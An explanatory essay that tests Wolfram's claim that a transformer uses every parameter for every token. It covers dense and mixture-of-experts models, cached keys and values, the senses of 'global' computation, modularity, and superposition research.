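# Is transformer computation global? Parameter use, sparsity and modularity

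## Where does the claim that every parameter is used for every token come from?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and most other large language models. These models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Their parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that the network multiplies or adds when it runs. In February 2023, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram wrote in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, a long explanation for general readers, that ChatGPT has to do a calculation involving every one of its 175 billion weights each time it generates a token.

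The same month, Bill Benzon drew a conclusion from that sentence in a post on his blog New Savanna, *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* (2023). If ChatGPT visits every parameter each time it generates a token, he wrote, "that sure looks 'global' to me." His passing remark raises the question of whether a trained network has separate working parts, as an engine has a fuel pump, or whether the whole network does everything at once.

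### What happens in a forward pass

Wolfram's sentence describes a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers* presents the whole procedure as a short computer program, using the dimensions of GPT-3, the network from which OpenAI built ChatGPT. The program was written by an engineer on Anthropic's interpretability team, which tries to work out what algorithms trained networks run.

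The input is the text so far, as a list of tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000. The network uses a table to look up a vector for each token, here a list of 12,288 numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream. The network keeps one such vector for each token position, and every layer reads it and adds to it. The individual numbers need not mean anything by themselves. The engineer suspects that transformers store far more than 12,288 features there, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

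GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with two stages. The first is attention, the only operation that moves information between positions. Each layer has 96 attention heads. For each position, a head uses three sets of weights to compute a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 128 numbers. It takes the dot product of the query with the key of every position up to and including the current one, which gives each position a score. It then converts the scores into proportions that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. A fourth set of weights expands the result back to 12,288 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream.

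The second stage is the feed-forward layer, which handles each position on its own. It consists of 49,152 neurons. A neuron has a list of input weights, w_in, and a list of output weights, w_out, each as long as the residual vector. If x is the residual vector at some position, the neuron adds to it the quantity

f(w_in · x) × w_out

where f is a simple function, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. So a neuron measures how far x points in one direction and, depending on the answer, pushes it in another. All the neurons in a layer do this independently, and the layer adds up the results.

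After the last layer, the network compares the final vector with one stored vector for each entry in the vocabulary. This produces about 50,000 scores, which the network then converts into probabilities for the next token. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

The dimensions also show where the 175 billion weights are. In each layer, the attention heads hold 4 × 12,288² weights and the feed-forward neurons hold 8 × 12,288², about 1.8 billion in all. The 96 layers together hold roughly 174 billion, two thirds of them in the neurons, and most of the remaining weights are in the vocabulary tables. A standard transformer runs every head and neuron whatever the text is about, so it uses every weight for every token, apart from small exceptions such as the input table, from which it reads only one row per token. Wolfram used the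 figure to explain why ChatGPT can take a while to write a long text.

### A plan for a story

Benzon had been collecting short stories from ChatGPT and had found that they went through the same five stages, which he named Donné, Disturb, Plan, Execute and Celebrate. For example, a princess lives in a peaceful kingdom, a dragon arrives, someone makes a plan and carries it out, and everybody celebrates. Benzon took this regularity as a sign that the shape of the whole story is in place when the model writes "Once upon a time". Wolfram had said in a video that ChatGPT has no global plan and only looks for the best next word given what it has already written. Benzon mentioned the 175 billion weights while objecting to that statement.

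Benzon's post uses "global" both for a plan that covers a story from its first sentence to its last and for a calculation that uses the whole network to produce a single token. Neither implies the other, since a network could use all its weights without planning anything, and a program could plan a whole story with one small routine while the rest of its code does not run. Benzon wrote that he did not know how the global calculations related to the story trajectories. He offered a picture from dynamical systems, in which a story is a valley in a landscape and each pass through the weights keeps the model in the valley until it reaches the far end.

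He also posted the piece on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI, where *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* drew dozens of replies. Many of them disputed the plan. A GPT model carries nothing from one token to the next except the text, several people pointed out, so whatever plan it has, it must build again each time. Another reply brought up the chain rule of probability:

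P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The left side is the probability of a complete text, and the right side is a product of next-word probabilities. Drawing words one at a time from the correct next-word probabilities is therefore the same as drawing a whole text from the distribution of whole texts. If those texts are stories with beginnings, middles and ends, the samples will have them too. The five stages are therefore weak evidence for a plan beyond next-word prediction, though the network may still contain one, since getting those probabilities right might well require it.

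Only one of these replies addressed parameter use directly. Its writer was not sure what Benzon meant by "global", but noted that the network applies the same parameters at every position in the text and that ChatGPT always visits every parameter. That seems right. The network uses all its weights to produce "Once" and again to produce "upon", and it would use them all to continue a shopping list. Because this happens regardless of the text, it cannot be a sign that the model is following a plan for a story.

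### "Smeared" weights

The discussion led Benzon to change his formulation. In a 21 February update on New Savanna, he wrote that a conventional computer separates memory from processing, whereas a neural network mixes the two together. GPT is a neural network that engineers simulate on a conventional computer. Benzon now wrote that the plan for the story is in the weights but "smeared over a bunch of them", so the computer has to visit every weight before it can output a token.

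The "so" in that sentence skips a step. If the plan is spread across some of the weights, the computer only needs to use those weights. It uses the others too because the program runs the entire network each time, whether or not a given weight is relevant to dragons.

In another comment in the LessWrong thread, Benzon explains the role of the hardware to a critic who had told him that the model has no global plan. He starts from John von Neumann's observation, in *The Computer and the Brain*, that a neuron both stores and processes. Nobody yet has processors like that, Benzon says, so people program a virtual neural network on a machine with far more memory units than processing units, and the virtual network must then visit each memory unit at every step. This rather undercuts his first post. If every weight had its own small processor on a chip, the same network would produce the same tokens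 without any processor having to visit each weight. What remains of "global" is the claim that the plan is spread out over the weights, and the number of weights that a computer reads per token is no evidence for it.

That claim is also hard to pin down. One participant in the thread proposed a thought experiment in which a user tells ChatGPT to think of a number between 1 and 100 and reply only "Ready", then asks yes-or-no questions about the number. The participant believed that no number exists at the moment of "Ready" and that one emerges from the questions. When Benzon answered that the story plan is smeared through the weights, the participant asked whether the number is smeared through them too. Benzon replied that lots of things are. That is presumably true, since everything the network can do depends on its weights somehow. But "smeared" does not distinguish a plan that the model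 follows from a number that it has not picked, and it leaves open whether a given ability depends on most of the weights or on a few thousand.

### Token generation as a hologram

Benzon later connected the idea to the work of the mathematician Miriam Yevick, who proposed holography in the mid-1970s as a model for one kind of thought. A hologram stores an interference pattern that spreads information about every object over the whole plate, whereas a photograph stores each part of a scene in its own spot. A beam of light carrying part of the pattern can bring back the rest. Yevick held that step-by-step symbolic processing suits geometrically simple objects, while complex ones, such as faces, need what she called holographic or Fourier logic. She described this logic as "one-shot" because illuminating the plate searches the entire memory in a single operation.

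Benzon thinks of the generation of a token in the same way, as one unitary operation on an associative memory, with the prompt as the beam of light. He grants that the computer physically performs many operations, some in parallel and some in sequence, but holds that at the level of the virtual machine the operation has no internal logical steps and no transfer of control from one part to another. The same view appears in the plan of a book that he announced in June 2026. New Savanna's *New Book Project* (2026) calls the forward pass the "atomic processing unit" and describes concepts as patterns smeared across billions of parameters, with no specific addresses. (Anthropic's language model Claude drafted that outline from Benzon's material, at his request.) The outline compares a forward pass to the frames of brain activity that the neuroscientist Walter Freeman described, in which large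 areas of the cortex fall into a common pattern about ten times a second.

A forward pass resembles a hologram more from the outside than in its internal workings. A standard transformer has no branching instructions and produces no output until the pass is over. But the 96 layers run in strict order, each using what the earlier ones have added, whereas light reaches all of a holographic plate at once. Benzon did not think of the interior as uniform. In the exchange where he brought up Yevick, he observed that language models seem to handle syntax in their first few layers, and asked why different kinds of information should sit in different layers. The question would make little sense if every layer held every kind of information.

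### What would count as a part

The outline also appeals to the psychologist Karl Lashley, who removed pieces of cortex from trained rats and failed to find any one piece that held the memory of what they had learned. Researchers use a similar method, called ablation, on neural networks. They choose a component, which is any part of the network they can switch off separately, such as an attention head or a neuron. They then replace its output with zero or an average value and see what changes. This is easy in a transformer because a head or a neuron only adds to the residual stream, and the experimenter can leave out that addition. Ablation measures whether a component affects the output, not whether its weights take part in the arithmetic.

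A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose carries out a particular behaviour, such as working out which of two people a pronoun refers to. They usually test it by ablating the rest of the network and comparing the output with the full model's. The closer the match, the more faithful the circuit. A small, faithful circuit would mean that the behaviour needs only a small part of the network, even though the forward pass runs all of it.

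"Sparse" has two meanings here. A network has weight sparsity if most of its parameters are zero, and activation sparsity if most of its neurons are at or near zero on any given input. Suppose a neuron has 12,288 input weights and 12,288 output weights, the size GPT-3 uses, and none of them is zero. Whenever w_in · x is negative, the function f described earlier returns zero and the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream, but the computer has still done the multiplications. A network of such neurons could have no weight sparsity and a great deal of activation sparsity, and Wolfram's statement would be true of it.

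The idea of a module is much older than transformers. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) described nearly decomposable systems, using the example of a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room will reach the same temperature after a few hours, while the rooms still differ from one another. After a few days the whole building will be at one temperature. In a table of how readily heat flows between each pair of cubicles, the large numbers form blocks, one per room, and the numbers outside the blocks are small. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends on them only through their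 overall temperatures.

A module is a group of parts that interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest. Some interaction between modules is allowed, just as rooms in a building are still separate rooms when some heat passes between them. Researchers look for two kinds of modularity in neural networks. Structural modularity means that the groups are visible in the pattern of connections. Functional modularity means that separate parts do separate jobs, so disturbing one part leaves the other jobs intact. A network might have functional modularity without any obvious structural modularity.

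### The argument in three steps

With these terms it is possible to set out the line of thought that starts from Wolfram's sentence:

1. Every parameter takes part in the calculation of every token.
2. So the computation is global: it is the work of the network as a whole.
3. So the network has no modules.

Benzon asserts the first two, taking the first from Wolfram. The third is a further inference that he does not draw, and his question about why layers hold different kinds of information suggests the opposite. His vocabulary still makes the inference easy. If each concept really were smeared across nearly all of the network's billions of parameters, it would be hard to see how any group of parts could have its own function. The sentence about smeared concepts in the outline on New Savanna comes closest to the third step, but it concerns how the network stores concepts and leaves open whether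 some parts interact more strongly than others.

Wolfram does not infer the third step from his premise either. In the same essay as the statement about 175 billion weights, he remarks that it seems critical in practice to "modularize" things, as transformers do and brains probably do. He is referring to the architecture that engineers design in advance, in which attention heads work side by side and particular neurons connect only to particular others. He leaves open whether training then produces further modules that nobody designed. He found some structure when he averaged neighbouring weights in the matrices of GPT-2, an earlier and smaller model that he used for his illustrations. He presumes that this structure encodes features of human language, but cannot say which.

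## Is every parameter really used for every token?

The kind of model that Wolfram described uses nearly all of its parameters for every token. Engineers call such a model dense, meaning that it runs every attention head and every neuron for every token. In a large dense model, about half a percent of the parameters go unused for a given token. But many recent large models are not dense, and some use only about a twentieth of their parameters for each token. "Used" is also ambiguous, because a computer can multiply by a weight without the weight affecting the answer.

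### Two operations per parameter

Almost all of a transformer's weights are in matrices, which the network multiplies by vectors. Each number in the result is a sum of products, one for each number in the input vector. The computer therefore multiplies each weight by an input number and adds the product to a running total, so a matrix of a million weights takes about two million operations, whatever its shape.

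*Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) counts the operations per token for each matrix in a layer of a GPT-2-style model. If H is the length of the residual vector, the query, key and value matrices of all the heads take 6H² operations, the matrix that expands the heads' results takes 2H², and the feed-forward neurons take 16H². The total is 24H² operations for the layer's 12H² weights, or two per weight. The 174 billion weights in GPT-3's layers therefore take about 348 billion operations per token.

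The count omits some small sets of parameters, such as the scale factors used to normalise the residual vector. Each scale factor requires only a multiplication, instead of a multiplication and an addition. The network still uses these parameters for every token, so they are consistent with the premise.

Attention also involves arithmetic that uses no parameters at all. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a study of how language models improve with size, puts the cost of a forward pass at roughly

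2N + 2LnH

operations per token. N is the number of parameters, leaving out the tables for vocabulary and positions, L is the number of layers and n is the number of tokens in the text. The second term covers the dot products of queries with keys and the averaging of the values. Both multiply numbers that the network has just computed by other numbers that it has just computed.

Since N is 12LH², the ratio of the second term to the first is n/(12H). With GPT-3's dimensions, the second term adds less than one percent for a text of 1,000 tokens. It would equal the first term at about 147,000 tokens, far more than GPT-3 could take in. A model of the same design that could process a text that long would still use all its weights for every token, but they would account for only half of the arithmetic.

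### The vocabulary tables

The largest exception in a dense model is the table that turns tokens into vectors. If Anyone Builds It's *A Full Description of an LLM*, from the online supplement to a book about the dangers of AI, describes the parts of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and the table holds a row of 16,384 numbers for each, about 2.1 billion in total. To process a token, the network reads only that token's row, so it uses all but about 0.5% of its parameters.

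The exception makes up a much larger share of the parameters in small models, because they need the same vocabulary as large ones. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) covers a set of small models with a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. Their input and output tables are equal in size and together hold between 15% and 67% of the parameters. In the smallest model, about a third of all parameters are therefore in an input table from which the network reads only one row per token. The paper leaves the input table out of the parameter count it uses to estimate arithmetic, but includes the output table.

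The tables make up a smaller share of a model's parameters as it grows. If engineers increase depth in proportion to width, doubling the width multiplies the parameters in the layers by eight but only doubles the size of each table. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) uses this relationship in a formula for the compute needed for a forward pass. In that formula, the ratio of the output table's compute to the layers' compute is proportional to N^(-2/3), where N is the number of parameters in the layers.

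The network uses the whole output table, because it multiplies the final residual vector by every row. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same table for input and output. They read one row at the start of the forward pass and multiply by the whole table at the end, so they use all of it for every token they generate.

Some models also have a table of positions, with one row for each place in the text, and here too they use only one row per token. Llama 3.1 405B has no such table and instead encodes positions with trigonometric functions.

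### Stored keys and values

*If Anyone Builds It* describes the model as repeating the whole process from scratch for each new token, and says that running Llama over 1,000 tokens takes about 810 trillion operations. That figure follows from the rule of two operations per parameter per token (2 × 405 billion × 1,000). Starting from scratch would take slightly more than 810 trillion operations for the next token, and more still for the one after.

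In practice, the software can avoid most of this work. An attention head at any position uses only that position and earlier ones, so adding a token at the end of the text doesn't change the residual vectors, keys or values before it. So the software stores the keys and values from every layer. When a new token arrives, the software runs only that token's position through the network. At each layer, it adds the new key and value to the store, compares the new queries with the stored keys, and averages the stored values.

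Suppose Llama writes 100 tokens in reply to a prompt of 1,000. If the software reprocessed the whole text for each new token, it would have to run 104,950 positions through the network. With stored keys and values it runs 1,099, about a hundredth as many. But it then has to keep about 258,000 numbers in memory for every token, because each of Llama's 126 layers computes 8 keys and 8 values per token, each a list of 128 numbers.

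Companies also reuse stored keys and values when a customer sends the same long document twice. Mistral AI's page on its largest model, *Mistral Large 4*, lists $0.70 per million input tokens and $0.07 per million for input already in its cache.

Storing keys and values saves the computer from redoing the arithmetic for old tokens, but it doesn't reduce the number of parameters used for the new token, which still passes through every layer and takes about 810 billion operations. The earlier tokens of a prompt can skip the output table, because the software needs probabilities only after the last token.

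### Multiplying by zero

Made of Bugs points out that reading a row from the input table is mathematically the same as multiplying the whole table by a vector with a one in the chosen token's place and zeros everywhere else. If a programmer wrote it that way, the computer would multiply by all 2.1 billion numbers in Llama's table, and the model would produce the same text. So how many weights take part in the arithmetic depends partly on how someone wrote the program.

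A small example shows why. Take a matrix with the rows (2, 5, 1), (4, 3, 7) and (6, 8, 9), and multiply it by the input (0, 1, 0):

2×0 + 5×1 + 1×0 = 5

4×0 + 3×1 + 7×0 = 3

6×0 + 8×1 + 9×0 = 8

The computer multiplies by all nine weights, but the result is just the middle column. You could change the other six weights to any numbers and this input would still give (5, 3, 8). Those weights can matter for other inputs, such as (1, 0, 0), which would give the first column.

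When a neuron's function f returns zero, its output weights, like those six weights, have no influence on the token. Its input weights do matter, because they produce the zero. A small change to one of them would usually leave the result at zero, but a large enough change could switch the neuron on.

Only some choices of f produce exact zeros. Other common choices, including the one in Llama, usually return a number close to zero, so the output weights have a very small effect instead of none. Researchers have to measure how many neurons are at or near zero on an ordinary token, because the operation count is the same however many there are.

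Skipping these multiplications is hard because the computer must first multiply by all of a neuron's input weights, which is half of the work, to find out that the neuron is off. It could skip more if a faster calculation predicted which neurons would be off.

### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model has a cheap calculation of this kind built in. Engineers replace some or all of its feed-forward layers with a set of separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, and add a small network called a router. As CometAPI, a seller of access to AI models, explains in a guide to one such model, the computer runs only the experts that the router selects for a token and skips the rest. In a typical design, a token passes through such a layer as follows:

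1. The router takes the token's residual vector and computes a score for each expert, usually by means of a dot product with a list of weights for that expert.
2. The software picks the few experts with the highest scores.
3. Each of these experts processes the vector in the same way as an ordinary feed-forward layer.
4. The layer takes a weighted sum of their outputs, in which a higher score gives an expert more weight, and adds it to the residual stream.

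The next layer has its own router and experts, so the selection starts again there. For each token, the computer skips the weights of the unselected experts entirely, whereas in the small matrix above it still multiplies the weights by zero. The premise is therefore false even in its most literal sense.

Developers describe these models by their number of total parameters and of active parameters, which are those the model uses for a given token. Mistral AI announced Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reports that the model's technical documentation gave 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion (4.7%) are active. The company released the weights later that month, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* cites a slightly higher active count from the accompanying model card, about 52 billion, which would be 5.0% of the total.

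The model card also lists 128 experts, of which each token uses four, plus one more expert that all tokens share. Four experts are only 3.1% of the 128, but the active share of parameters is higher because every token also uses the shared expert, the attention heads and the output table. If everything outside the 128 experts runs for every token, that part of the model works out to about 20 billion parameters, and the four selected experts add about 32 billion across all the layers.

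Mistral Small 4, from March 2026, uses the same fraction of its experts per token but is a much smaller model. Mistral AI announced it with 119 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, and 4 of 128 experts used per token. The company's documentation page, *Mistral Small 4* (2026), puts the active parameters at 6.5 billion. The difference may come from how the parameters were counted, for instance whether the vocabulary tables were included. By either count, the model uses about 5% of its parameters for each token.

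Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is larger and selects a smaller share of its experts. The announcement on Kimi's website lists 2.8 trillion parameters. The model activates 16 of its 896 experts, or 1.8%, for each token, according to the company's statement in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*.

### Over a longer text

These percentages are for one token. Different tokens can go to different experts, so a passage of text uses many more of them. Suppose that a layer has 256 experts and that the model picks 8 of them at random for each token. Any particular expert then has a 248 in 256 chance of being left out each time, and the share of experts that the model has used at least once after t tokens is, on average,

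1 − (248/256)^t

This gives 3% after one token, 27% after ten and 96% after a hundred. Mistral Large 4 and Mistral Small 4 would give the same figures, since 4 out of 128 is the same proportion as 8 out of 256. With Kimi K3's 16 out of 896, the share after a hundred tokens would be about 83%.

Routers choose experts based on the residual vector rather than at random, so a text that keeps to one subject may keep using the same ones. If a model uses some experts much more often than others, the passage will cover fewer of them than the formula predicts. The size of this effect depends on whether experts specialise, but even fairly uneven routing would use a large share of the experts over a few pages.

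The prediction of the next token also depends on earlier tokens, because the network reads their stored keys and values. The experts that processed those tokens helped produce the keys and values in every layer after their own. After a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the first word of a reply may therefore depend on nearly every expert outside the last layer, even though the model runs only a few of them to process the latest token. Whether the model "uses" the other experts for the new word depends on whether one counts only the latest step, as active-parameter figures do, or everything that led up to it.

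### Which models the premise fits

Wolfram's sentence fits dense models such as GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, apart from their lookup tables. Developers still release dense models. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) presents three small ones, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, together with Mistral Large 3, a mixture of experts that uses 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters per token.

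Mistral Large 3, Mistral Small 4, Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3 do not use every parameter for every token. Size alone does not determine whether a model does, since Llama is more than three times as large as Mistral Small 4 and uses nearly all of its parameters. But *If Anyone Builds It* calls Llama one of the last large models not designed to use only part of its parameters for each token. The supplement, written in 2025, says that newer designs aim to use a quarter or an eighth, and the Mistral models from 2026 already use much less.

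Nobody outside the company can check whether many commercial models use every parameter for every token, because developers do not usually publish the code of their most capable systems. Wolfram's sentence may or may not be true of the versions of ChatGPT that people use today.

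## Does using every parameter make a computation global?

Using every parameter does not make a computation global. A dense model such as GPT-3 uses nearly all of its weights for every token, but that doesn't determine how the work is organised inside it. Wolfram's sentence establishes only one of at least five senses in which a computation can be "global", and using the same word for all of them makes it easy to assume the rest.

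### Five meanings of "global"

Wolfram's sentence is about arithmetic: every parameter enters the calculation. Someone who calls a computation global might instead mean that

- the output depends on every input,
- every part of the network has a sizeable effect on the output,
- each item of information is spread over many units, or
- one plan governs the whole text.

A network can use every parameter without having any of these other properties. Suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b. Its first layer computes a + b and a − b, and its second layer computes the sum and the difference of those results, which are 2a and 2b. The network uses all eight of its weights, each of which is 1 or −1. Yet its first output doesn't depend on b, because the contributions of b cancel.

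Such exact independence is unusual in a transformer. An attention head converts its scores into proportions with a formula that never gives exactly zero, so the next-token probabilities normally depend at least slightly on every token so far. How much they depend on a particular token varies from text to text. *The Transformer Paradigm* (Giunti and Garavaglia, 2026) describes attention as building further weights from the current input, in addition to those fixed in training. The model uses the same number of parameters whether a head attends to a token strongly or barely at all.

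Part of a model can also be used in the arithmetic but have little or no effect on the result, as with a neuron's output weights when its activation is at or near zero.

Information does not have to be spread out either. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network with six neurons to output the absolute values of three numbers. In the trained network, each number had its own pair of neurons. One measured how far the number was above zero and the other how far it was below, and their sum was the absolute value. A computer running the network would still multiply by all the weights, including those that connect a neuron to numbers that do not affect it.

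A network can use every parameter without having a plan. If its only input were the latest word, it could use every weight at each step and still have no information about whether the story had a dragon in it.

### A dense matrix with two separate channels

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has no zeros. It turns (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b), so each output depends on both inputs. Judged by its weights, it is as global as a 2×2 matrix can be.

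We can also describe the same numbers by their sum and difference. The two outputs add up to 3a + 3b, three times the sum of the inputs. The first output minus the second is a − b, the same as the difference of the inputs. The matrix therefore contains two independent channels, one that triples the sum and one that leaves the difference unchanged. Geometrically, it triples the length of vectors along (1, 1) and leaves vectors along (1, −1) as they are.

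For example, the matrix turns (5, 1) into (11, 7). The sum goes from 6 to 18 and the difference stays at 4. The input (6, 0) has the same sum but a difference of 6, and the matrix turns it into (12, 6). The outputs still sum to 18, and only their difference has changed. The computation is functionally modular because disturbing one channel leaves the other intact.

An experimenter who ablated the inputs one at a time would miss the separate sum and difference channels, because setting a to zero changes both. Removing single weights wouldn't reveal them either, because each channel uses all four weights. To switch off the difference channel and leave the sum channel alone, the experimenter would have to change every weight to 1.5.

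A basis is the set of directions used to write down a vector. The matrix is dense in the basis of a and b. In the basis of their sum and difference, the same operation has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), so half of its entries are zero. The number of zeros therefore depends on the choice of basis as well as on the computation.

### Parity with sparse wiring

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. An XOR gate computes the parity of two bits. For a longer string, a circuit can send the first two bits to one gate, send the result and the third bit to a second gate, and so on. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the gates output 1, then 0, then 1. The final 1 is the correct parity because the string contains three ones.

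A string of n bits needs n − 1 gates. A thousand bits take 999 gates with 1,998 input wires in total, whereas a single dense layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand neurons has a million weights. Yet flipping any bit always flips the answer, and so does inverting the result of any gate. So a circuit can be global in its dependence on inputs and in the effects of its parts even though each gate receives only two bits.

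The same function can also be computed in a modular way, by dividing the thousand bits into ten groups of a hundred, computing the parity of each group separately, and then combining the ten results. This also takes 999 gates. Each group's parity is computed without any information from the other groups, and only a single bit is passed on, so each group is much like a well-insulated room in Simon's building.

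If damage makes one group give the wrong result, the final answer is wrong, but the other nine groups still compute their parities correctly. An experimenter who looked only at the final answer would find every part essential and might conclude that the circuit has no modules. They would need to look at the intermediate results to see the groups.

### Which changes of basis are allowed

The two-by-two matrix has separate channels because it is symmetric, meaning that exchanging its rows with its columns leaves it unchanged. Every symmetric matrix, even one with random entries, only stretches, shrinks or reverses vectors along some set of perpendicular directions. All other matrices can also be split into separate channels if the output may use a different basis from the input. A network consisting of a single matrix would therefore always be modular in this sense, so calling it modular would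 not distinguish it from any other single-matrix network.

Neurons limit this independence. They apply the function f to each number separately, and f turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a layer applies f to the outputs of the matrix. The input (1, −1) has a sum of 0. The matrix leaves it unchanged, but f turns it into (1, 0), which has a sum of 1, so the difference channel has affected the sum channel. When both outputs of the matrix are positive, f does nothing and the channels stay separate, so they are independent only for some inputs.

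Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when something in the architecture, such as f, makes its directions special. The neurons of a feed-forward layer form a privileged basis. They argue that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating all its vectors and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the stream rather than meaningful single numbers.

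But a method that is free to search all directions can find structure that the network does not use. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a layer of neurons with random weights whose inputs are zeros and ones, with only a few ones. If the layer is wide enough, then for every pair of inputs some weighted sum of the neurons gives their AND (1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise) with only a small error. Nobody trained this network to compute ANDs, and nothing in it uses them. Finding an AND in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training put it there.

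The tools that researchers use on real models have a related weakness. One of them, the sparse autoencoder, learns a large set of directions and describes a network's activity as a combination of a few of them at a time. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. To show that the network uses a direction, a researcher has to change the activity along it and check whether the network's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

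### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that the text is in French. Vectors of 12,288 numbers can point in at most 12,288 mutually perpendicular directions. A network can represent more features than that if their directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

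Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which a network has to store two features in a single number. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the network stores the first minus the second. The stored number is 1 if only the first feature is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. One neuron can then recover the first feature by replacing negative values with zero, and another can recover the second by reversing the sign and then doing the same.

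The code fails when both features are present, because the result is again 0. If the features are independent and each occurs in one input out of 100, both occur together in one input out of 10,000. Without superposition, the network would have to drop one feature and would be wrong whenever that feature occurred, once in 100 inputs. The function f in the neurons is essential here, because a linear readout, which has no such function, can account for at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

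Errors of this kind are called interference. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two numbers and found that the solution depended on how rare the features were. When all five were always present, the network stored the two most important ones in separate directions and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

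Superposition may explain why many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. It also makes ablation harder to interpret, because switching off such a neuron disturbs every feature that uses it. A researcher might then mistake two separate features that share a neuron for a single process.

### Computing with shared weights

A network also has to compute with its features, and separate computations can share weights too. In an extreme case, *Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues, 2019) stored many models in a single set of parameters and retrieved them individually. Training any one model for thousands of steps did not significantly disturb the others.

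Elhage and colleagues found that training can produce shared computation without anyone designing it. They trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Computing each value separately takes two neurons, so the network had enough for only 20 features. When features were common, each neuron served one feature. As features became rarer, some neurons began to serve several, and when each feature appeared in only one in a thousand inputs, all the neurons served many.

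Hänni and colleagues study a harder task, computing the AND of every pair among m inputs. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, or m(m − 1)/2 neurons. Theirs connects each neuron to a random selection of inputs and makes it respond if at least two are on. To find the AND of inputs 7 and 12, for example, one averages all the neurons connected to both. Some of these neurons may respond because of other inputs, but if few inputs are on at a time, this is rare and the average is close to the right answer.

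The number of neurons in this design grows only with a power of the logarithm of m, far more slowly than the number of pairs, but this comparison applies to very large networks. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million inputs the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion. The formula also divides by the square of the permitted error, so an error of 0.1 gives 2.5 trillion neurons, ignoring unknown constants. A million inputs form only about 500 billion pairs, so using one neuron per pair would take fewer neurons.

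There is a limit to how many computations can share a network. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider networks that can compute any chosen list of ANDs, depending on their parameter settings. Each list needs its own setting, and there are so many possible lists that the network needs a large number of parameters. They conclude that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although the same neurons could store exponentially many. Shi and colleagues point out that the limit applies to an architecture that must be able to handle every task in the family, and that a network for one particular task may need far fewer neurons.

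Since a layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights, the number of computations it can hold grows roughly with the number of weights. A post on the Alignment Forum, *circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It fits many small circuits into one large network. If the large network is D neurons wide, each circuit is d neurons wide and at most z circuits are active at once, the number of circuits that fit is roughly

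D² / (z²d²)

leaving out constants and logarithms. With D = 10,000, d = 10 and z = 5, this gives 40,000 circuits. If every circuit had its own neurons, there would be room for 1,000.

In this construction, using all the weights every time does affect the computation, because it adds noise that the network has to suppress to keep the circuits separate. Because circuits share neurons, some activity from the active circuits spills into idle ones. In the next layer, the weights of the idle circuits multiply this spillover like any other input, and some of the result returns to the active circuits as noise. The function f removes much of the disturbance, because a neuron that serves only idle circuits returns zero if the disturbance is small. The rest grows with the total number of circuits.

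It is less clear how many circuits a network can hold in practice. A follow-up post, *rotations in superposition*, tests such a network with weights set by hand. According to a comment under the post, the method works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, where T is the number of circuits. By that standard, the network in the example could hold 4,000 circuits instead of 40,000, and a network could hold more circuits than it could with separate neurons only if D were over 250 times d. The networks that the commenter could run on a laptop were too small to allow much superposition.

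### What training finds in small networks

These constructions show what weights can do, but training may find different solutions. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute all pairwise ANDs, typically with 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 neurons. Most weights are zero in Hänni and colleagues' design, but in the trained networks every neuron had a nonzero weight for every input, either a small positive one or a somewhat larger negative one, in no discernible pattern.

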